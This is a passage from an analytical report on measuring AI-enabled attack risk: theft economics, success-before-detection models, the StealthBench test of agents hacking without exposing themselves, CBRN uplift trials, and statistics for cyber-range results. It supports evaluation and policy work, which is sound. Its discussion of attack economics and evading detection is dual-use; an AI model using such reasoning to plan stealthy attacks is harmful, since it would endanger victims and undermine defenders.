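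A curve that fits ordinary thefts can still be badly wrong about the largest ones. The log-normal curve for the first half of 2026 implies that only one hack in 60,000 would take $6 billion or more. Less than four months later, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Thefts by a well-funded state may follow a different distribution from everyone else's, in which case a curve fitted to all thefts describes neither group well.

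TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korean hackers. Five of those thefts brought in $9.1 billion, 71 percent of the total. In 2026, North Korea stole about $1 billion before taking six times as much from Binance.

North Korea does not seem to need these enormous thefts to cover its costs. The other 95 thefts brought in $3.7 billion, or about $39 million each on average. If an attempt cost $1 million and one in twenty succeeded, each success would cost $20 million, including the failed attempts, and the average theft would still make a profit. The crew in the invented case needed the large payoff because its ordinary successes lost money. An attacker whose ordinary successes are profitable can continue without a rare large one, though it would be richer with one.

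The same may be true of many thieves who steal less, since $219,000 is far more than most of the costs per success in the evaluations described earlier. But TRM Labs counts only successful thefts, so its figures don't include what attackers spent on failures. They may also leave out small, unreported thefts, which would make the true median lower.

Total losses are too erratic to measure how capable attackers are. In 2025, three hacks accounted for more than two-thirds of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2025). CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that losses fell from $6.48 billion in October 2026 to $268.8 million in November, and about half of November's losses came from one bank. Hackers' ability could not plausibly have fallen by 96 percent in a month.

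### When a few successes are enough

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI for espionage. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). It found flaws, moved through networks and extracted data. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies and technology companies, and succeeded in only a few cases.

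Suppose it got into three of the 30. A criminal would still have to persuade the victims to pay, and if each had a 21 percent chance of paying, the criminal would have about an even chance of earning nothing. A spy doesn't need the victims' cooperation, and one ministry's correspondence may justify the whole campaign, as long as the 27 failures don't cause serious trouble.

Money is unlikely to limit such a group. lucavauda cites an estimate of about $100 million for the design of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. If a state valued one success at that amount and spent $20,000 on each target, it would break even at one success in 5,000. But no spy service has 5,000 equally valuable targets. If it had 30 equally hard targets, tried each once, and the results were independent, a success rate of one in 5,000 would give it less than a 1 percent chance of any success.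 It would need a rate of 2.3 percent for an even chance and 7.4 percent for a 90 percent chance.

The number of successes is also a poor measure of what the spies gained. They choose targets for what they expect to find, so one break-in at the right agency could be worth more than five elsewhere. Criminal campaigns can at least be roughly compared by their takings, but even the spies may not know how much their stolen secrets are worth.

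### Tests scored in money

Most evaluations weight every task equally, however hard or valuable it is, but some cyber evaluations attach a dollar value to each success. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting a flaw) and adds up the bounties for the tasks a model completes. Other tests use smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model attacks copies of real contracts on a simulated blockchain, and the evaluators count how much it would have stolen.

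The two kinds of score can differ greatly. On a test made from all 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, a model that could repeat only the Drift and KelpDAO thefts would have a success rate of 1 percent and a score of $577 million. A model that could repeat only the others would have a success rate of 99 percent and a score of $395 million. The dollar score would show that the first model could do enormous damage, but not that the second could rob a hundred times as many victims.

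If a test has several tasks, and the model has a chance p_i of completing task i, which is worth v_i, then:

expected total = sum of p_i × v_i

When one task is worth far more than the rest, a single pass through the test can give a misleading total. Suppose one contract holds $50 million and 99 others hold $10,000 each. A model that always empties the small contracts and empties the large one in a tenth of its runs would score about $1 million in 90% of runs and about $51 million in the other 10%. Its expected total is about $6 million, which it would never score in any single run. Evaluators can avoid this problem by repeating the valuable tasks and publishing the success rate p_i and value v_i for each task. Readers could then work out the prospects of both a small crew and a large group.

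The dollar values may be a poor guide to what an attacker would earn. A bug bounty is what a company chose to pay for an honest report, and brokers who buy working exploits can pay much more. lucavauda cites one that offers up to $7 million for a full set of exploits against an iPhone. At that price and $20 a run, a search for such a set would break even at a success rate of one in 350,000, if a model could find it and the attacker could recognise and sell it.

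Simulated thefts leave out the work of keeping the money. After the Binance theft, the companies and organisations that control some of the stolen assets froze nearly $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of what the hackers had taken. A contract is also worth robbing only once, so if a hundred attackers use the same model, they have to share the simulated total, and the second to reach a given contract may get nothing.

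Tests on smart contracts also leave out many of the most lucrative attacks. TRM Labs counted 125 attacks on contract code in the first half of 2026, but these accounted for a small share of losses. Thefts of passwords and keys, and other attacks on the systems that control funds, made up about 15 percent of hacks and 76 percent of losses. They averaged roughly $24 million each, compared with $1.3 million for all other hacks. A model could score badly on contract code and still help with these larger thefts.

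### The attacker's gain and society's loss

Even a perfect estimate of what an attacker earns would not measure the harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 earned nothing, but the computing power OpenAI used to investigate was worth $4 million to $15 million, according to expert estimates that lucavauda cites from Fortune. When a company refuses to pay a ransom, the criminal earns nothing, but the company still has to restore its systems. US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency helps to fund North Korea's weapons programmes, a harm that is not included in any exchange's losses.

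Harm can also spread to people the attacker never targeted. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s Crypto Ambitions Dealt a Setback by Latest Hack* (2026) reports that a theft of nearly $300 million in April triggered a $10 billion run on the largest decentralised lending platform. Depositors withdrew more than thirty times the amount stolen, though most of them may have lost nothing.

A threshold has to account for both the attacker's gain, which helps determine how many people will attempt an attack, and the harm, which determines how much each success matters. Suppose a model can lock up the records of small clinics at $20 an attempt. Few clinics pay the ransom, so a success brings in only $600 on average, but cancelled treatment and repairs cost society $200,000. At a success rate of 2 percent, each success costs the attacker an average of $1,000, so criminals who want money will leave clinics alone.

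If a new model raises the success rate to 4 percent, each success costs $500 and makes a profit of $100. The rate has passed the break-even point of 3.3 percent, so attacks that hardly anyone had a reason to carry out now pay. Criminals who achieve 1,000 successes will earn $100,000 between them, while society loses $200 million. This would count as petty crime under a threshold based only on the attacker's profit. The danger has much more than doubled, because the new profit gives people a reason to make more attempts, but a threshold based on the success rate and the harm per success, with a fixed number of attempts, would show only a doubling.

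Profit matters less when the attacker wants to cause damage. Someone with a grudge against a clinic might gladly pay $1,000, so the old model was already dangerous when used by such a person. Profit also matters less in attacks meant to kill large numbers of people, where money may not help at all in predicting the number of attempts.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to combine these elements in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same four factors:

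expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. For one of the nine models, they then asked nine security experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could complete benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For the other eight, they used language models to simulate the experts. They used two benchmarks, one of which was BountyBench. The results suggested that the AI of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine cases, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase across those cases.

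This method can capture the jump in attacks on clinics only if the experts realise that a higher success rate will attract more criminals, which may not be easy. Their estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success. Evaluators put most of their effort into measuring p, which was already among the less uncertain parts of the calculation. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but argue that expected harm is a more concrete basis for agreeing on thresholds than capability alone.

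Expected harm is an average, so it can hide rare disasters, just as an average ransom hides a few huge payments. lucavauda recommends that companies also look at the losses in their worst simulated years. On the log-normal curve for cryptocurrency thefts, the average theft is $4.7 million, but one in a hundred exceeds about $70 million. A regulator might accept a thousand small thefts a year and still want to prevent a single theft that could make a bank fail, even if the expected losses were the same.

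## When failure is costly or there is only one chance

A thief who tries a different small firm each time can ignore most failures, but a spy who wants one ministry's files may have to stop once its security staff notice a failed attempt. The spy's chance of success depends more on how many attempts the staff miss than on how much each attempt costs.

### Success before detection

Suppose that an attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p. The defenders detect it with probability d, which ends the operation. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker can try again. If S is the chance of succeeding before detection, then:

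S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

The second term covers attempts that neither succeed nor attract attention, which leave the attacker exactly where they started. Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d)

The table uses a 2 percent success rate and a price of $20 an attempt, for an attacker who continues until success or detection.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Chance of success before detection | Average number of attempts | Average spending |
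|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 48 | $952 |
| 1% | 67% | 33 | $667 |
| 2% | 50% | 25 | $500 |
| 10% | 17% | 8 | $167 |
| 50% | 4% | 2 | $38 |

If the defenders detect 10 percent of attempts, a larger budget barely improves the attacker's chance of success. A budget of $480 pays for 24 attempts and gives a 15.9 percent chance. A budget of $10 million raises that only to 16.7 percent, because the defenders will almost certainly have ended the operation long before the money runs out.

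The expected cost per success is $1,000 in every row. With 10 percent detection, for instance, the attacker spends $167 on average for a one-in-six chance of success. Detection cuts average spending and the chance of success by the same proportion, so the cost per success doesn't show how likely a particular attacker is to fail. It is still the right figure for a criminal with 5,000 targets who loses only one target per detection. Trying each firm until success or detection would give that criminal about 830 break-ins for about $830,000.

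The spy's chance of succeeding before being noticed depends only on the ratio of p to d. A new model that doubles both leaves that chance unchanged, though it halves the criminal's cost per success. For a 90 percent chance, the spy needs p to be nine times d. That means a success rate of 1.8 percent if the defenders notice one attempt in 500, and 90 percent if they notice one in ten.

State operations against sensitive targets often fit this model. A failed attempt can alert the defenders and cause legal or political trouble, so Irregular suggests that a very high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

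Detection at one target can also expose an operation against others, for example if the defenders share what they found. If the first detection ends the campaign, the attacker averages p / d successes before then, which is two when d is 1 percent and 0.2 when d is 10 percent. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's AI still got into a few of its 30 or so targets, so either most of its failures went unnoticed or detection at one organisation did not protect the rest.

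The model can underestimate the danger of a low success rate, because attackers can do some of the work in private. Suppose an AI model builds a working exploit in 2 percent of attempts. A spy with a private copy of the ministry's software can try 50 times for about $1,000 without alerting anyone. The finished exploit might then have a 90 percent chance of working the first time the spy uses it on the real system. The 2 percent rate makes the attack more expensive but doesn't increase the spy's risk of being caught. Evaluators would need separate success rates for the steps that an attacker can rehearse and those that defenders can see.

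### How often models succeed without exposure

Few evaluations measure anything like d. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether AI agents could complete hacking tasks without exposing themselves. It ran eight models in 14 simulated scenarios, based on mistakes that agents had made in real security testing, and collected 771 usable runs. The agents completed the task in 68 percent of runs, but did so without exposing themselves in only 44 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of success without exposure, at 53.8 percent.

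The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Success without exposure | Success with exposure | Cost per success | Cost per unexposed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 27% | $0.72 | $1.08 |
| GLM 5.2 | 50% | 36% | $0.31 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 29% | $1.12 | $2.05 |
| Trinity Large | 35% | 6% | $0.76 | $0.90 |

Counting only unexposed successes raises the cost per success by a factor of 1.7 for GLM 5.2 and 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For both models the increase is less than a dollar, a negligible amount for an attacker. But the higher figure assumes that the attacker can pay for another run after an exposed success. GLM 5.2 had about seven exposed successes for every ten unexposed ones, and any one of those exposures could have ended a spy's operation.

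Trinity Large may suit such a spy better than its rank suggests. It tied for last in unexposed success, mainly because it often failed to complete the task, but it seldom exposed itself when it succeeded. Suppose an attacker faces a new random scenario on each attempt and stops at the first exposure. If failed runs never expose the attacker, the chance of an unexposed success before then is 85 percent with Trinity Large and 58 percent with GLM 5.2. If every failed run exposes the attacker, the chances fall to 35 and 50 percent. StealthBench's main measures count exposure only in successful runs, so they can't show which model is more useful to a spy. Evaluators who want to estimate d need to report exposure in failed runs too.

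Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In one scenario, the agents completed the task in 70 percent of runs but exposed themselves every time. In another, every run by every model succeeded without exposure. An attacker facing a target like the first can't improve the odds of avoiding exposure by running the agents more times.

These rates depend on the judgement of three AI models, which decided by majority vote whether an agent had exposed itself. The three were unanimous on 88 percent of runs, but that doesn't show that they were right, and all three were also among the models under test. Dawson and Wood did not check the verdicts against human experts or real detection tools. Their definition of exposure is also broad and includes needless damage to a target's data, which a defender might or might not notice. The agents' instructions never mentioned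 stealth, so the results describe how the models behave by default, and an attacker who asked for caution might get better results.

### Attempts that take months

In a chemical or biological attack, the model's output is a small part of what each attempt requires. The attacker also needs materials, a place to work and weeks or months of labour, and the work can poison or infect the person doing it. The attacker may not be able to tell whether the weapon works without using it.

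Suppose each attempt takes two months, succeeds 1 percent of the time, and ends in arrest or a disabling accident 5 percent of the time. An attacker who keeps trying has a 17 percent chance of succeeding before being stopped, but it would take almost three years on average for one or the other to happen. The chance of success within one year is about 5 percent. Better advice could change all of these numbers, whereas a lower price for using AI would not.

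Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had much better prospects than most people who might attempt such an attack, because it had hundreds of millions of dollars, members with scientific training, and its own facilities. Published chronologies list about ten chemical attacks and seven attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. Two of the chemical attacks caused more than 100 casualties. One killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and the other killed more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and sent thousands to hospital. There are no known deaths from the biological attacks.

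Two in ten and none in seven are poor estimates of a success rate. One group made all the attempts, so a single gap in its knowledge could have spoiled all seven biological ones, and several of the chemical attacks aimed to kill one person. The case is better evidence about detection. The biological failures attracted so little attention that the cult could keep trying for years, and the police raided its premises in force only after the subway attack. An attack that harms nobody may go unnoticed, in which case d is low and the attacker gets more attempts than a defender would hope.

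Other biological attacks have had limited effects. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill, all of whom survived. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government biodefence scientist, who already had skills that a novice would need to get from a model.

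#### Expert ratings of written plans

Because nobody can ethically test a complete attack, researchers ask experts to judge plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for imaginary scenarios. One group used only a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios featured a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model estimated each plan's chance of success.

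| Type of attack | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 7% | 2.6% |
| Chemical | 11% | 11% |
| Radiological | 23% | 21% |

These are averages for the plans that involved the model. Technical experts and experts in terrorist operations rated the plans separately, and the table gives the lower of the two groups' averages. By the study's criteria, the model provided material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

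The criteria would miss some changes that matter at low rates. To count as material, an increase had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's range, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. A model that raised the chance of a biological mass-casualty attack from 2 to 11 percent would not meet the criteria on that measure, even though it made the attack more than five times as likely. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, might still reveal the change.

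Gupta and colleagues also compared the plans' estimated chances of success with the success rate of past attempts. The chemical plans exceeded the historical threshold for mass casualties, but the biological plans did not. The historical rate is a questionable standard for safety because catalogues can include only attempts that somebody discovered. They omit people who gave up quietly, so the recorded success rate is too high, and so is the threshold based on it. A model could also lead more people to try, which would increase the harm even if each person's chance of success stayed at its historical level.

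### The laboratory trial of novices

A convincing written plan can still fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

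The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Working alone and with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

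The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, but nine successes across both groups are too few to measure the effect well. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the interval for the rate with AI runs from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

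Less demanding measures favoured AI. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this method after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of partial progress.

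#### What the low completion rates show

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also makes a very large effect unlikely, because the result would almost certainly have been different if AI had raised the completion rate to the 40 percent that the planners assumed.

But 5 or 6 percent is not negligible. Nine people with minimal experience completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours. The figure is a rate per person, after as many attempts as that person could fit into eight weeks, so it isn't comparable with the 2 percent chance per attempt in the earlier examples. It also doesn't show how the other 144 would have done with another eight weeks. Some may have been close to finishing, and others might never have succeeded.

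A real attacker would find the work harder in some ways. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and for one task the organisers analysed their samples and returned the results within a day. The participants also never had to combine their separate tasks into one continuous process. In other ways the work would be easier, because an attacker could work more than four hours a day, study at home and continue past eight weeks. Since the differences go both ways, 5 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a real attacker's chance of success.

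The low success rates may also owe less to poor laboratory skills than they first seemed to. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the molecular cloning task (joining pieces of DNA), 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of their choices as correct. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed while carrying out the lab work. The notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

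If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also work more carefully. Still, the models often gave wrong advice on a step that needed no laboratory skill, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could give quite a different result.

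#### Evidence from other studies

Studies of work on a computer have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as a group that used only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34 percent with AI. Both results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a person can write a workable protocol and then fail to carry it out.

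Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This is consistent with the trial, in which 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI. Comparing the two results would require the success rate behind the institute's statement and the rate for similar people without AI.

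Experts also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, but more than nine in ten failed to complete the whole sequence.

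Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the study doesn't show that novices could use it for dangerous work. But a person who can send instructions to such a laboratory needs much less hands-on practice than the participants in Active Site's trial did.

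More trials would help more than further argument about this one. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes running similar trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out while the trial was under way. The co-author also notes that it covers only novices following established methods, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. Experts need less help to become dangerous, so a reassuring result for novices leaves much of the risk unmeasured.

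### Small chances of extreme harm

An attack can be too likely to fail to be worthwhile for the attacker and still be a serious risk to society, which bears the harm from all attempts combined. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack will almost certainly fail, and may die or go to prison. But if 200 such people try each year and their results are independent, there is an 18 percent chance each year that at least one succeeds. If a success kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year.

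A low success rate may not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive. Such a person may also overestimate their chances, particularly if a model gives them a confidently worded but faulty plan. The success rate that makes an attack worthwhile to the attacker is therefore a poor guide to the rate society can tolerate.

Only the harm a model adds counts against it, and the laboratory trial leaves that amount very uncertain. Suppose 100 people in a decade have the will and the equipment to attempt a biological attack. Without AI, 6.6 percent of them complete the laboratory work, and 1 percent of those who do go on to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 660 deaths. The trial's confidence interval is consistent with AI lowering that toll by about 500 or raising it by about 1,070. The combined estimate of 1.32 times the baseline would add about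 210 deaths. A result that is not statistically significant can therefore still be consistent with a large increase in deaths.

The 100 people, the 1 percent and the 10,000 deaths are all invented. Each could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the answer more than anything the trial measured. A bigger trial would narrow the interval for the laboratory work but would not measure how many people want to carry out such an attack.

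#### Whether this reasoning justifies too much

If a large enough harm can always offset a small probability, this kind of multiplication seems able to justify any restriction. Someone could claim that a chemistry textbook has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a billion deaths, which comes to one expected death. If this doesn't persuade the publisher, the critic can raise the number of deaths or slightly raise the probability, and no experiment could show that the new figure is wrong. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

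One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in 10,000. But then whether we ignore a risk depends on how we divide it up. If 100,000 people each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, each falls below the cutoff, yet there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A cutoff makes sense only when applied to the total probability. In the example of 200 attackers, that total is 18 percent a year, far above the cutoff. The objection is much stronger against a total risk of one in a billion than against many small risks that add up to a substantial one.

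Expected harm doesn't justify every restriction, because restrictions also do harm. Suppose that a strict filter on biology questions would prevent a tenth of the 660 deaths in the earlier example, or 66 in a decade. If the filter also delayed medical research that would have saved 100 people, more people would die with the filter than without it. A small chance that a model helps to stop a pandemic should count in the same way as a small chance that it helps to start one. A narrower filter that blocked only a few dangerous requests might prevent most of the 66 deaths with little delay to research.

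The objection still holds against restrictions that depend on numbers no evidence can test. Nothing we could observe today would distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance that a model leads to human extinction from a one-in-a-trillion chance. If a proposed restriction is worthwhile at the first figure and pointless at the second, the decision depends on whichever number its supporters happened to pick. The objection fails where people have attempted the attack before, evaluators can measure some of the steps, and the restriction remains worthwhile across a plausible range for the rest. For example, the chance that a novice completes the laboratory work is uncertain, but a trial can measure it, and a finding of 50 percent would rightly alarm people.

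How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on whether a company can correct a mistake. The METR post argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying trial. This reasoning applies to models people can use only through the company's own service. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so it would need stronger evidence of safety before release, even if its best estimate of the risk were the same.

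## Measuring low rates and interpreting zero successes

The calculations so far have mostly treated the success rate as known. Evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of runs, often only ten on long tasks.

### What ten runs can establish

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the natural estimate of its success rate is 30 percent, but very different rates could produce the same result. A model with a true rate of about 7 percent would succeed three or more times in ten about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 65 percent would succeed three or fewer times about as often. The range between those two rates is a 95 percent confidence interval, which means the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of experiments.

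The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

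In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no route that the designers had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

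| Model | Range | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
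| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of successes on The Last Ones, but that alone is weak evidence of improvement. Two versions with the same true success rate of 45 percent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy, even if Sol made only a few attempts.

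Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Excluding that run is reasonable, but counting it as a failure would lower the interval's lower bound from 72 percent to 62 percent. With samples this small, readers need to know about every excluded run.

An interval of 7 to 65 percent matters less to an attacker who can keep trying than to one who has a single chance. A full-length run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If a run with Mythos Preview cost the same, a success would cost on average about $130 at the top of the interval and $1,270 at the bottom. A criminal who hopes for a $75,000 ransom could afford either. A spy with one chance would probably succeed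 at the top of the interval and almost certainly fail at the bottom.

### What zero successes rule out

If a model never succeeds, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent runs all fail, equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

95 percent upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. The shortcut gives 30 percent because it is less accurate for small samples. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, its true rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

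Irregular's cryptographic task, with its 1.7 percent success rate, shows how easily a test can miss a real ability. An evaluator who stopped after 41 runs would have had an even chance of seeing no successes. Zero successes in 41 runs only puts an upper bound of about 7 percent on the model's success rate, so it would have been wrong to report that the model couldn't do the task.

Ruling out very low success rates quickly becomes expensive. To show that a rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row. On The Last Ones, 300 runs would cost roughly $25,500 with Claude Opus 4.6, $13,800 with GLM-5.2 and $360 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, if every run used its full 100-million-token allowance. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row, or $600,000 at $20 a run. If one run succeeds, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same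 bound.

These bounds also assume that every run attempts the same task. If 30,000 failures are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the upper bound on the average success rate is one in 10,000, but the upper bound for each task is one in 100, because each task was run only 300 times.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Evaluators can estimate a very low success rate with fewer runs by testing the steps of an attack separately and multiplying their success rates. If a model passes each of four steps 10 percent of the time, the product is one in 10,000, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate it. But multiplying these rates assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. Suppose one run in ten starts with a good plan and passes all four steps, while the other nine pass none. Each step still has a 10 percent success rate and the product is still one in 10,000,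 but the model completes the whole attack in one run out of ten.

Mary Phuong and other Google DeepMind researchers used a more careful version in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided tasks into milestones and started each test from a point where the earlier milestones were already complete. Multiplying the resulting success rates accounts for dependence between steps. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, so the chance of completing the whole task is one in 400. A hundred full runs have a 78 percent chance of producing no successes, and typically 95 of them will fail at the first milestone. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about as much computation as 100 full runs, since each milestone is only part of the task. In a simulation of this example, testing the milestones separately made the variance of the estimate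 9.5 times lower.

Researchers who later tried the method on ten simple computing tasks found that it usually worked if they required the model to pass every milestone in order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, which is what matters to an attacker, the true success rate fell outside the method's margin of error on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were generally too low. On a puzzle hunt through folders of files, the estimate was 39 percent and the true rate was 79 percent. Models skipped milestones, guessed intermediate answers or took routes nobody had planned for, such as solving a running problem in marathons per hour.

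The estimate also depends on where the model starts a milestone. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the model's true success rate was 1 percent when it had to pass the milestones in order. Starting the second milestone from the model's own, rather poor, solutions to the first gave an estimate of 0.1 percent, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3 percent. Small errors in the rate for each step also compound over a long attack. If each of ten steps has a true rate of 40 percent but the test conditions raise it to 50 percent, the estimate for the whole attack will be about nine times too high.

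#### Help from an expert

If a model can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert guide it. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, which the testers rank by how likely the model was to choose them. The expert picks the highest-ranked one that makes progress. If that action is number i on the list, the testers assign the step a probability of 1 / (i × (i + 1)). They then multiply the probabilities of all the steps.

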